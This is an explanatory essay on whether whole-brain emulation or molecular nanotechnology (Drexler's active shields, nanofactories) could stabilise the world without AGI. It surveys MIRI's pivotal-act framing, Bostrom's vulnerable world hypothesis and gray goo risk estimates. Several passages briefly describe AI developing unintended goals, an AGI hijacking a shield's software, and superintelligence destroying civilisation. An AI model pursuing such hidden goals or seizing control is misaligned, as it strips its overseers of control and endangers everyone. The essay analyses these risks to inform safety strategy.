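# Whole-brain emulation and molecular nanotechnology as ways to stabilise the world without AI

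## The problem of stabilising the world, and the two technologies proposed for it

Neither whole-brain emulation nor molecular nanotechnology exists yet. Whole-brain emulation would run a particular person's brain as software. Molecular nanotechnology would use molecular machines to manufacture things by putting atoms or molecules in designed positions. Since 1986 a few writers have argued that one or the other could get humanity through a period in which a single government, company or small group might be able to destroy civilisation. In the oldest proposals the danger was nanotechnology itself. Now it is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including science.

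If many actors can build a technology, and a single misuse or accident is enough to end civilisation, then the risk can be high even if most of them are careful. Suppose a hundred laboratories each have an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing the disaster (the figures are only illustrative). The chance of avoiding it is about 37 per cent over one year and below 1 per cent over five. Persuading half the laboratories to stop raises the five-year figure to about 8 per cent. A safeguard must therefore work on every actor, including those who do not want to cooperate, and it must keep working.

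### From a good outcome back to the present

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2017), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. It attached a "strategic background" to its December 2017 fundraising appeal. In it, MIRI started from a good outcome, asked what would most likely have brought it about, and repeated the question until the answer was something people could do today.

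In the good outcome, humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and then brings it about. Nobody can yet say much with confidence about that future, and anyone who rushed to lock in one version of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a *stable period* in which to gain the knowledge and judgement to choose well. People who expect a catastrophe within a few decades will not choose well, so the stable period cannot begin until the *acute risk period* ends. The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could soon destroy the world with AGI and nothing reliably prevents it.

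MIRI expected that somebody would have to use a technology that removes the acute risk in order to end the acute risk period. It thought several future technologies might work, and that the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have AGI develop it. MIRI had in mind an AGI that carries out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks and has no more capability than those tasks require. The system would have to be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. Only a project with a large enough lead would have time for that work, and its developers would need to understand in detail how their system solves problems. They could have that understanding only if leading researchers had steered early on towards designs that people can understand.

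*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that this chain describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well, and is not MIRI's own plan, as some readers had thought. The chain therefore does not estimate how likely such a world is, and in 2017 MIRI did not believe that any existing project met its conditions.

Alignment researchers call an action large enough to end the acute risk period a *pivotal act*. The definition deliberately excludes a useful new safety technique, because every careless developer could carry on as before. The standard example of a pivotal act is a swarm of tiny machines that melts the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* objects to one actor doing this, because an institution willing to carry out a pivotal act has bad side effects on the world around it, which could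 outweigh the benefit or prevent the act. The essay still favours a large change in humanity's course, as long as it does not all come from one person, institution or AI system. The dispute seems to me to be about who should act, and both sides accept that small improvements will not be enough.

The stable period resembles what the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call a *long reflection*, an extended period of safe deliberation about values before humanity makes irreversible choices. People disagree about how long it would have to last and whether it is a good idea.

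### Dangers other than AI

The same reasoning applies to technologies other than AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

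As an example, Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail, because if a government closed its physics departments, many idle physicists would try to work out why. By the time governments seized glass and batteries, many cities would already have been destroyed. Bostrom considers it luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

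The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly its present condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and they have no reliable way to solve their worst coordination problems with each other. Human motives also vary so widely that there are always a few people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

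Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group nobody can deter, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Halving their number would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to bring civilisation down with a future technology. It might take one, hundreds or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the group shrinks it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, halving makes the difference between disaster and survival in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

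Bostrom thinks that giving up technological development altogether is hopeless and would itself be a catastrophe. That leaves extremely effective policing, for dangers that any individual could unleash, and effective global governance, for dangers where states have strong reasons to act destructively. As an example of such policing, he describes a world where everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the feeds. This would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Bostrom grants that such a system could entrench a despot, and that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would show a better way. Nanotechnology and emulation have to be compared with these two options.

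In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the degree of vulnerability changes with technology and institutions. This seems the more useful question. His earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), used the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on what people have already invented. For instance, it matters whether an effective missile shield comes before or after several countries have deployed intercontinental missiles. But Nielsen also expects that no defence may work against some recipes, in which case the only protection is to keep people from developing them.

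### What the two technologies are

Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes whole-brain emulation as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. An *emulation* is one running copy. The method copies intelligence without necessarily explaining it. It requires a *connectome*, which is a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them, and *functionalisation*, which means finding the rules by which neurons respond and change so that the map can run. Researchers distinguish emulation from simulation. As the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) defines the terms, a simulation only has to match a system's outputs, whereas an emulation reproduces them through the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail.

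To emulate a human brain, technicians might preserve a volunteer's brain with chemicals after death, cut it into tens of millions of slices, each at most a few hundred atoms thick, and photograph every slice under a microscope. Computers would trace each neuron from slice to slice, and other software would supply the rules by which the neurons act. When the program started, the emulation would wake up remembering the volunteer's childhood and able to continue the volunteer's work. Its owners could copy it like any other file. On fast enough hardware it could also think faster than a living person, so writers on the subject distinguish *calendar time*, measured by outside clocks, from the emulation's *subjective time*. At a hundredfold speed, one calendar year would hold a century of thought. No such emulation exists for any animal. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists the minimum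 requirements for an emulation as the wiring, certain non-neuronal cells, hormones, neural activity and the changes that activity leaves in the wiring, and reports that no existing brain model has them all.

Molecular nanotechnology, or atomically precise manufacturing, goes back to 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman asked what people could make by arranging atoms one by one. Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes the field, credits its co-founder Eric Drexler with working out the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a reissue of the book, Drexler writes that atoms make up soil, air and water in one arrangement and ripe strawberries in another. Industry today handles atoms in bulk, by melting, cutting and mixing materials. Drexler's alternative is *mechanosynthesis*, forming chemical bonds by mechanically pressing molecules together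 at a chosen spot.

Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes the result as an automated factory with conveyor belts, rollers and swinging robot arms, but a million times smaller and working a million times faster. A *nanofactory* would be a machine that uses molecular nanotechnology to build products large enough to hold or live in. A strawberry plant already uses molecular machinery to make strawberries from soil, air and water, and the hope is to make engineered products in a similar way.

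### Defence, enforcement and faster thinking

A technology could stabilise the world by direct defence, so that the dangerous thing can still happen but no longer does much harm. Nielsen's example is fire, on which the United States spent more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, through better materials, alarms and inspections. These measures reduce the harm from fires, though matches are as dangerous as ever. For nanotechnology, the corresponding proposal is Drexler's *active shield*, a widespread automatic system that detects and disables dangerous nanomachines. Direct defence is very attractive because nobody needs to control what everyone else is doing, but it fails against a recipe for something that no defence can stop. Nielsen also points out that society can often defend itself only as fast as its institutions act, while discovery may go much faster.

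Enforcing a ban works earlier, by finding and stopping the people who are building the weapon, so the enforcer does not need to survive it. Both technologies have advocates for this use. Advanced nanotechnology might give one actor the physical means to disable computing hardware everywhere, as in the GPU example. Emulation might supply the enforcers, since a state could copy a few trusted inspectors and police officers as often as needed. These copies could help staff Bostrom's surveillance scheme, which requires a very large number of watchers and someone to watch them. The drawback of both technologies is that whoever can enforce the ban can probably enforce other things too.

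Only emulation offers faster thinking. If the obstacle is an unsolved problem, such as how to align an AGI, fast emulations would have more time to work on it. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan by a researcher who goes by davidad, calls running the researchers faster a third way, besides slowing AI down and making alignment research more productive. The same speed could shorten a long reflection. But thinking faster does not by itself stop anyone from building dangerous technology. It helps only if the emulations find an answer before someone else causes a disaster, and if somebody then acts on that answer, which again requires defence or enforcement.

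### Why leave AI out, and what that means

MIRI's chain includes an aligned AGI, and many people doubt that anyone knows how to build one. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* uses natural selection to illustrate the difficulty. Natural selection favoured organisms that left many descendants but could not put that goal into their brains. It instead produced a desire for sex, which served the goal well enough until people invented contraception. Knowing what evolution selected for does not make people stop using it. A developer who trains an AI on its behaviour may likewise end up with a system that has a goal other than the one intended. MIRI's own confidence has not grown since 2017. MIRI (2024) refers to its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" after it reevaluated its strategy in 2021–2022.

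An emulation seems to avoid part of this difficulty, since nobody has to specify its values. It starts with those of the person who was scanned, whom others may have known for decades. The davidad dialogue suggests that an upload of human origin might therefore come with a better guarantee than a language model. Nanotechnology avoids the difficulty more simply, because a nanofactory under human control needs no goals of its own. Neither technology removes the danger posed by the people who control it. Nielsen insists that the same is true of AI, since a perfectly obedient system would still be a catastrophe in the hands of a doomsday cult.

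All of this applies only if people, rather than an AGI, develop the technology. Some plans begin with AGI and would ask it to invent emulation or nanotechnology, and MIRI's "risk-mitigating technology" could well be one of the two. The finished machine might be identical either way, but developers who rely on an AGI must first solve enough of the alignment problem to trust it with the job, so this route doesn't avoid that problem. People can still use ordinary software, such as a program that traces neurons through microscope images, because it can make errors but doesn't form plans of its own.

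The case for the human-built route therefore depends largely on timing. In 2017 MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period, though it thought less likely paths still deserved some resources. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, forecasts AGI within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and concludes that emulation will most likely arrive after AGI.

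Advocates can answer that the order in which technologies arrive is not fixed. Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development* is to slow dangerous technologies, without having to prevent them for ever, and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or not long after. Emulation and nanotechnology are much harder to classify as dangerous or protective than Bostrom's examples, which are discouraging laser methods of enriching uranium and supporting better ways of detecting secret weapons programmes. Bostrom names atomically precise manufacturing as a possible source of black balls, alongside biological weapons and AI, and Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the fear of machines that multiply out of control back to the 1910s. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that emulated people might be well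 worth their risks in a world that already faces AGI, but objects to the research needed to create them. It argues that researchers will understand parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole one, and that AI developers could use those parts to build *brain-like AI*, which borrows the brain's algorithms without copying any particular person. Work meant to put emulation ahead of AGI could then make AGI arrive sooner.

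## Drexler's active shields: nanotechnology as a defence against nanotechnology

Chapters 11 and 12 of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) contain the oldest of these plans. Drexler expected that the first people to build with molecular machines would soon be able to make weapons that nobody had a defence against. He wanted them to use the same machines to build the defence first.

Drexler's basic machine was the *assembler*, a microscopic device that follows instructions to put molecules together and can therefore make copies of itself. If each assembler copied itself every thousand seconds, the descendants of one would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, provided they never ran out of chemicals. An assembler that depends on a vat of special chemicals would run out, but an engineer could design one that feeds on leaves and soil, and living things might not outcompete it. Drexler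 described artificial plants that could crowd out real ones even if their leaves were no more efficient than the solar cells of the time. He also described tough artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything, blow about like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. Nanotechnologists called this threat the gray goo problem.

Drexler was at least as worried about deliberate misuse. A bomb can only destroy things, but a state could use molecular machines to infiltrate and govern a territory. A state that had automated its factories and police would no longer need its subjects to cooperate.

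### Why Drexler did not rely on a ban

Drexler considered several ways to keep assemblers from being built and thought they would all fail. If some researchers hold back, or one country stops its own researchers, others will do the work. A worldwide treaty would need inspectors, but the research that leads to assemblers goes on in ordinary laboratories for medicine, chemistry and computing. Every country has good reasons to continue it, and a secret weapons programme would look much like this ordinary research. Enforcing the treaty against a nuclear-armed state would risk nuclear war.

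In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued the opposite and called on humanity to relinquish such technologies. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, recounts that Joy's essay alerted many campaign groups to the danger, and that one of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the usual reply that a ban would fail, and that the first to stop would be the responsible groups, who would otherwise have worked on defences. The book quotes the commentator Glenn Reynolds, who recalls that Britain outlawed private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later fell on London. The example is weak because nearly seventy years separate the two events, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since a single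 country that carries on is enough to defeat a ban. By late 2003 Joy also wanted to "give the good guys a head start".

### From a cautious leader to limited assemblers

Drexler expected somebody to build assemblers, so he wanted careful people to build them first, with a lead over everyone else. He had in mind a coalition of cooperating democracies. As in MIRI's chain, the lead would give them time to proceed cautiously.

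The leaders would first have to study assemblers without letting any escape, so Drexler proposed sealed laboratories. He imagined a thumb-sized device that plugs into a computer. Inside the device, assemblers build and test whatever the user has designed. Only information can pass through the plug, and breaking the casing triggers the destruction of the contents. Thousands of people could then work on nanotechnology, including defences, without being able to take a replicator out of the laboratory.

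Limited assemblers would come next. They could make a certain range of products, but not unrestricted assemblers. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, restates the idea as a division between experimental devices and approved products. Once a device passed inspection, special-purpose machines could make it cheaply and in any quantity, so people could have what they wanted without breaking a safety rule. This would remove much of the public pressure to release the dangerous machines.

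Rival governments would still be under pressure to develop unrestricted assemblers of their own, and sooner or later one of them would. Drexler wanted a shield to be in place by then, but he and his co-authors had limited confidence in this approach. In *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, they answer "a clear yes" to whether people of goodwill can use nanotechnology safely, and "an apprehensive maybe" to whether the world can keep the peace.

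### How a shield would work

Drexler modelled active shields on the immune system. White blood cells circulate through the body before any infection begins, and they recognise and destroy bacteria and viruses. An active shield would protect the environment in the same way. Drexler called it active to distinguish it from a fixed wall.

The defenders would have to be spread through soil, water and air beforehand, because replicators would keep multiplying while defenders travelled to an outbreak. Each defender would examine the particles it came across and compare them with what belongs there, such as living cells and approved products. This classification is hard, and a shield could fail by missing a threat or attack the biosphere by mistaking bacteria for one. A defender that found a dangerous replicator would disable it or take it apart, and signal nearby defenders so that more arrived or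 local factories made more.

An attacker might destroy the defenders before they could raise the alarm. The novelist Marlow (2004), in *The Superswarm Option*, therefore suggests that every defender continually transmit an all-clear signal to those nearby. The counterattack would begin when the signal weakened or stopped, so jamming it would also trigger the defence. An attacker could still counterfeit the signal, so Marlow suggests using encryption and keeping a running count of the legitimate transmitters in each area.

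Drexler illustrated the political side with a shield against missiles. It would detect the launch of a thousand missiles, classify this as an attempted first strike, and fire at them. If it could respond only to massive flights of missiles, its owners could not use it to attack anyone or to blockade space. It could even be unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, and no general would give it daily orders. Other countries could inspect it to check what it would and would not do. He hoped that a nanotechnological shield with an equally narrow trigger would protect everyone without threatening anyone.

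Nobody could test a shield against real attackers before one was needed, so Drexler proposed running both sides of the arms race in the laboratory. One team would design replicators and another would design defences, until they knew the minimum needed to win reliably. He expected the defenders to have overwhelming amounts of hardware, with designs based on the equivalent of "a million-year lead in technology". AI systems were to provide that lead by doing the engineering, so the original plan partly depended on AI.

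### How much warning would there be?

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast runaway replicators could spread and eat the environment, a process he calls *ecophagy*. He supposed that the simplest machine able to live on biological matter would need about 70 million atoms and have two molecular arms, each performing about a million operations per second. It could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. Moving the arms a hundred times faster might cut the copying time to one second, but the machine would run much hotter, and heat makes molecular machinery unreliable. For example, one force sensor that gives a wrong reading 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature would do so 16 per cent of the time at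 about 730°C.

In the fastest kind of growth, where every new part goes to work at once, the mass of replicators after time *t* is

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the copying time. One replicator weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators. Growing from the first figure to the last takes 76 copying times, or a little over two hours at 100 seconds each. If each machine has to be complete before it starts copying, the same growth takes about 109 doublings, or three hours.

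Freitas estimated that replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced ones. Distance therefore offers good protection against an accident in one laboratory, but almost none against a planned attack launched from many places. Scarce elements might also slow replication. Early designs contain far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying take up to 41 times as long, although a better design might need less sulphur.

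Heat is the most important limit. Freitas assumed that taking living matter apart and rebuilding it would release about 100 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram. Climatologists would notice about 4°C of global warming at once, and replicators working slowly enough to stay near that threshold would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would be detected sooner. On the same assumption, consuming all life in two hours would release heat more than 500 times as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight. Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every case he examined early enough for defenders to respond. He recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by satellite, alongside research on defensive machines.

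The whole process would take twenty months, but the warning could be much shorter. In steady exponential growth, the replicators have consumed only about a thousandth of their food ten doublings before the end. They could also spread out before they start eating. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* points out that once the machines are spread throughout the biomass, their travel speed no longer limits the damage. By Freitas's figures, a trillion replicators could sit about 20 metres apart over the whole surface of the Earth and weigh less than two milligrams in total. No satellite would detect their heat. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* concludes that the defence has to detect stealthy replication even at very low concentrations. Satellites might be enough for an accident, but defending against someone who deliberately spreads the machines first would require something like Drexler's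 shield, already in the soil.

### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

Drexler's early proposals relied on small machines that copy themselves. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that manufacturing doesn't need such machines. A nanofactory would hold its molecular tools fixed in place. One factory could still make the parts for another, so production could grow very quickly. But the tools could not move about, feed on natural materials or mutate, and they would stop working if somebody unplugged the factory.

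*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a think tank, of what else a free-living replicator would need. It would have to move through the environment, keep out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light, and carry a full set of its own blueprints with a computer to read them. It would also have to break down whatever it found into simple ingredients and build machinery from them. Fitting all of this into a tiny device would take a lot of deliberate engineering, and CRN concluded that nanofactories pose no risk of creating gray goo by accident. Freitas had also thought an accident highly unlikely.

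Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. This is much easier to defend than a ban on nanotechnology, because such machines have little commercial or military use, so a government gives up almost nothing by agreeing. But the ban would not stop someone who wants to cause destruction. It also does not cover weapons that ordinary nanofactories could make, which Phoenix and Drexler considered the greater danger because they would be easier to build and would attract more investment. A shield was therefore now more likely to face a government's arsenal than the self-replicating machines it was originally meant to stop.

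### Three other ways to organise the defence

CRN focused on the factory itself. In 2003 its founders, Phoenix and Mike Treder, proposed that a single, closely supervised programme should develop the first nanofactory and then distribute copies widely. Each copy would make only approved products, check with an outside authority before making them, and disable itself if tampered with. Users could still design things by combining ready-made microscopic blocks. Phoenix and Treder hoped that few people would go to the expense of developing an unrestricted factory if a restricted one already met their needs.

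This is Drexler's limited assembler on a global scale, and it needs no machines in the soil. It requires one programme to stay ahead of all others and nobody ever to break the locks, because a single unrestricted factory could make more. It also doesn't give a rival government what it most wants, weapons that its opponents cannot veto. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, rejected both relinquishment and leaving matters to the market, and admitted that after years of study CRN had found "no simple solution".

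The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, stayed closer to Drexler's original idea. In 2006 Michael Vassar and Freitas drafted its NanoShield proposal, which builds on Freitas's recommendations and describes a worldwide system to detect and destroy free-living replicators. The proposal therefore deals best with runaway replicators, a threat that Phoenix and Drexler had come to consider less pressing.

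In the 2010s writers at Foresight Institute tried to solve the problem of who controls the shield. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann compare three kinds of monitoring. Top-down surveillance invites abuse. If everybody can watch everybody, people can check those who watch them, but they lose their privacy. The third kind, which they prefer, is a network of automatic monitors that reveals nothing to anyone until it detects something on a list agreed in advance. A bomb-sniffing dog works in roughly this way, since it alerts its handler to explosives but reveals nothing else about the contents of a bag. The nearest precedent is ThinThread, which William Binney developed at the US National Security Agency. It kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced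 it with a system that lacked those protections.

Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* develops this into a "multipolar" shield, with many parties each owning a part. The design assumes that any single part can become corrupt, so every part would monitor the others as well as the outside world, and if one went rogue the rest could together overpower it. The designs would be open for anyone to inspect, and all parties would switch the system on at the same moment. Neighbouring monitors can detect a machine attacking someone, but they cannot easily detect it secretly passing private information to its owner. If the system hides what it observes, it is also hard to check that it keeps that information secret. And since the monitors act on sensor reports, anyone who controls the sensors can mislead them.

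### Arms races

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the physicist Mark Gubrud (1997) argued that states would go to war over nanotechnology before anyone could settle such matters. He reasoned that if the machines that make weapons can copy themselves in 15 minutes, a country could go from a small stock to the limits of its raw materials and energy in about a day. Its force would double every 15 minutes, so a rival that started one hour late would face an opponent sixteen times as strong. During the Cold War neither superpower could gain much by starting a build-up a day early, but with this technology each side would have to start as soon as it suspected the other of doing so.

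The weapons would also give an advantage to whoever struck first. The two sides' machines would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, and the more of them there were, the closer each would be to an enemy. An attacker could send an encrypted order to strike everywhere at the same instant, while the defender's warning could travel no faster than light. Gubrud thought nuclear weapons might not prevent war either. Deep shelters, cheap interceptors and tiny sabotage devices might make them less frightening, or the same factories might produce warheads by the million.

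Other writers reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Treder added that nuclear programmes are large enough to track, whereas a country could design nanotechnological weapons quietly and produce them overnight. Countries that make everything at home would also trade less and have less to lose from a war. Vandermolen (2006), in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, expected build-ups within weeks or months and urged the United States to start work on cooperative international regulation before the technology arrived. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed Freitas's hard numbers but raised concerns about the paper. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply on the same mailing list, observed that even if Freitas was right in every detail, the world would still have to survive better jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons, which would come long before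 microscopic machines fought over the biosphere.

Drexler's plan is especially vulnerable to Gubrud's argument because it needs a cautious leader. Gubrud expected several countries to reach the technology at about the same time. He thought that gaining a few years' lead would be extremely expensive, and would give a country at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order on everyone else. He doubted that a democracy would attack a large nuclear power that had not provoked it. If he is right, the leaders might well have time to design a shield, but they would have to deploy it in full view of frightened rivals.

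Gubrud thought states could still verify that nobody was mass-producing weapons, if they let each other monitor their territory. Secret laboratories would be hard to find, but the most threatening part of a build-up is the sheer mass of weapons. States would have to agree to the monitoring in peacetime, since a serious crisis would break a weak agreement. He saw no safe alternative to an integrated international security system. His proposal answers part of his own objection, but it relies on inspectors and treaties, whose weakness led Drexler to propose shields.

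### The shield as a weapon

An attacker chooses the time, place and design of an attack, while a shield has to work everywhere against every design. Drexler accepted that a shield would have to face everything intelligent opponents could build, but he argued that the defenders could prepare for years, occupy the ground first and have far more hardware. A replicator must also carry equipment for finding food and copying itself, which a factory-made defender doesn't need. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares the defence with firefighting, where extinguishers, sprinklers, fire brigades and water-dropping aircraft deal with progressively larger fires. The comparison works well for accidents but less well for attacks, because attackers can study the defences and design replicators to get past them.

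The shield also has a dangerous gap at the start, because nobody can build it without working nanotechnology, and by then the threat may exist too. Drexler hoped to shorten the gap by designing ahead, since engineers can simulate molecular machines long before they can make them. Peterson and colleagues point out that each side also learns from this advance work that the other might deploy first. Even a country that wants no conflict then has a reason to attack, for fear that its rival will. They see "no simple answer" to this, and without one, countries can only hope to switch on a shared shield at the same time.

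A working shield would itself be the most powerful weapon on Earth, because its machines would be everywhere and could identify objects and take them apart. Joy feared that it might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere, and in reply to Freitas he called such a defence "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone deploying it. Active shields seemed suicidal to Marlow because he thought they required an infallible non-human intelligence. His own swarm would follow fixed programs and have no central command, so that healthy parts could destroy faulty ones. But he conceded that nothing could stop it if it turned against its makers on a large scale.

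Splitting up control helps when one part breaks down or one owner turns hostile, but it does little against a flaw that every part shares, because no working part is left to intervene. To guard against such flaws in critical systems, Drexler had recommended having independent teams build different designs for the same job. That would reduce the risk of a common failure, but it would also mean more designs to test and more chances for one to misfire.

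Even if an active shield never malfunctions, the people who write its rules decide what counts as a threat. Foresight Institute acknowledges "the great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". It responds that automated surveillance and enforcement are coming anyway, and that a system with built-in checks is better than one without them. If so, the multipolar shield is the least bad option, but that is not a reason to develop nanotechnology faster.

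### Would it stop AGI?

A shield of this kind would not stop anyone from building AGI, because it detects physical objects. Foresight Institute notes that biotechnology, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons all leave something physical to observe, unlike AI. A dangerous program runs on the same chips as a harmless one. The shield might stop a hostile AGI from doing damage with replicators or engineered viruses, but it would do nothing about cyberattacks or manipulation. An AGI that broke into the shield's software would also gain control of machines everywhere.

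Peterson and colleagues therefore treat AGI as a separate problem. They want computers rebuilt on more secure foundations and many AGIs serving different people, so that no single AGI can take over. An active shield could help directly only if its owners also used it to disable computer chips, which would mean enforcing a ban.

Bostrom drew a broader conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human being, should arrive before advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive the dangers of both, because nanotechnology would not remove the danger from superintelligence. Developing superintelligence first would leave humanity only that danger to survive, since a superintelligence that served humanity well could then remove most of the danger from nanotechnology.

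Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation if people face it without superintelligence, that superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, and that a successful superintelligence eliminates the danger from nanotechnology. The chance of survival is then 70 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7) if nanotechnology does. Developing nanotechnology first would be safer only if the risk from superintelligence fell from 30 per cent to below 12.5 per cent in the years between the two.

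Bostrom recognised that the risk from superintelligence might fall if it arrived later, since people would have longer to learn how to control it. An advocate of shields could therefore argue that a world safe from nanotechnological war, with better institutions and tools for enforcement, would handle AGI far more carefully. But a shield alone leaves AI developers free to carry on, and nanotechnology would give them much better computers. Gubrud warned that assemblers could produce machines with so many active parts that artificial intelligence would far exceed human level. He still preferred assemblers to come early, so that the world would have a better chance to get used to self-replicating industry before AI sped everything up. His preference concerns the danger of war and does not show that AGI would be any safer.

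## What a nanofactory would require, and how far atom-by-atom construction has got

Drexler described his molecular machines mostly in words in *Engines of Creation*. He published the calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The book reports no experiments, but uses standard physics and chemistry to work out how accurate, fast and efficient machines with molecular parts would be if somebody could make them.

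### Holding a molecule still

Heat keeps every molecule moving, so an arm that holds a molecule over a chosen spot always wobbles. The arm behaves roughly like a spring, and its typical error in any one direction is

σ = √(kT/s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the arm's stiffness, the force it takes to bend the arm by a given distance. At room temperature (300 K), an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has a typical error of 0.02 nanometres. That is about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

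Rare large errors do the damage. The chance that the tip is more than a distance r to the side of its target at any given instant is

P = e^(−sr²/2kT).

Suppose a miss of 0.1 nanometres is enough to attach the molecule to the wrong atom. An arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre would miss by at least that much 30 per cent of the time. At 10 newtons per metre the figure falls to about six in a million, and at 20 to about three in a hundred billion. The error rate falls exponentially as stiffness rises, which is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond and similar materials. The robot arm in *Nanosystems* is short and thick, about 100 nanometres tall, with around four million atoms and a stiffness of about 25 newtons per metre.

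Cooling also reduces thermal vibration. At 4 K, the temperature of liquid helium, thermal energy is 75 times smaller than at room temperature, so a flexible arm can be as precise as a much stiffer one at room temperature, until quantum effects set a limit. Thermal vibration therefore doesn't rule out a nanofactory. But a room-temperature nanofactory needs very stiff molecular arms, and the most obvious way to make them requires an existing nanofactory.

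### From one bond to a finished product

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random, and chemists choose ingredients and conditions so that most reactions give the product they want. In mechanosynthesis, a tool carries one reactive molecule to one spot and keeps it away from everything else. The same bond could form at thousands of places on a diamond surface, and the tool's position determines where it forms.

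The tool must hold its cargo firmly on the way to the product and then release it. Release will usually happen if the cargo's new bond to the product is stronger than its old bond to the tool, because pulling the tool back then breaks the weaker bond. The factory also needs tools that remove atoms, for instance to strip off the hydrogen that normally covers a diamond surface and expose a reactive spot, and a way to reload each tool after use.

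*Nanosystems* contains designs for machine parts built bond by bond, including gears, bearings, pumps and motors, some with only a few thousand atoms. One kind of bearing is a ring that turns inside a sleeve. If the ring and the sleeve have different numbers of atoms around them, the bumps on one never all fit into the hollows of the other at once, so the ring turns with little friction. Nobody has made any of these parts, though chemists have simulated several.

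The factory would then join small parts into larger ones in stages, a method Drexler called *convergent assembly*. In Ralph Merkle's version, each stage joins eight cubes into one twice as wide. Thirty stages are enough to go from a nanometre to a metre, because thirty doublings multiply the width by about a billion. The last stages resemble an ordinary factory, with a few large arms moving slowly. Nearly all the work happens at the smallest scale, where the molecular tools are.

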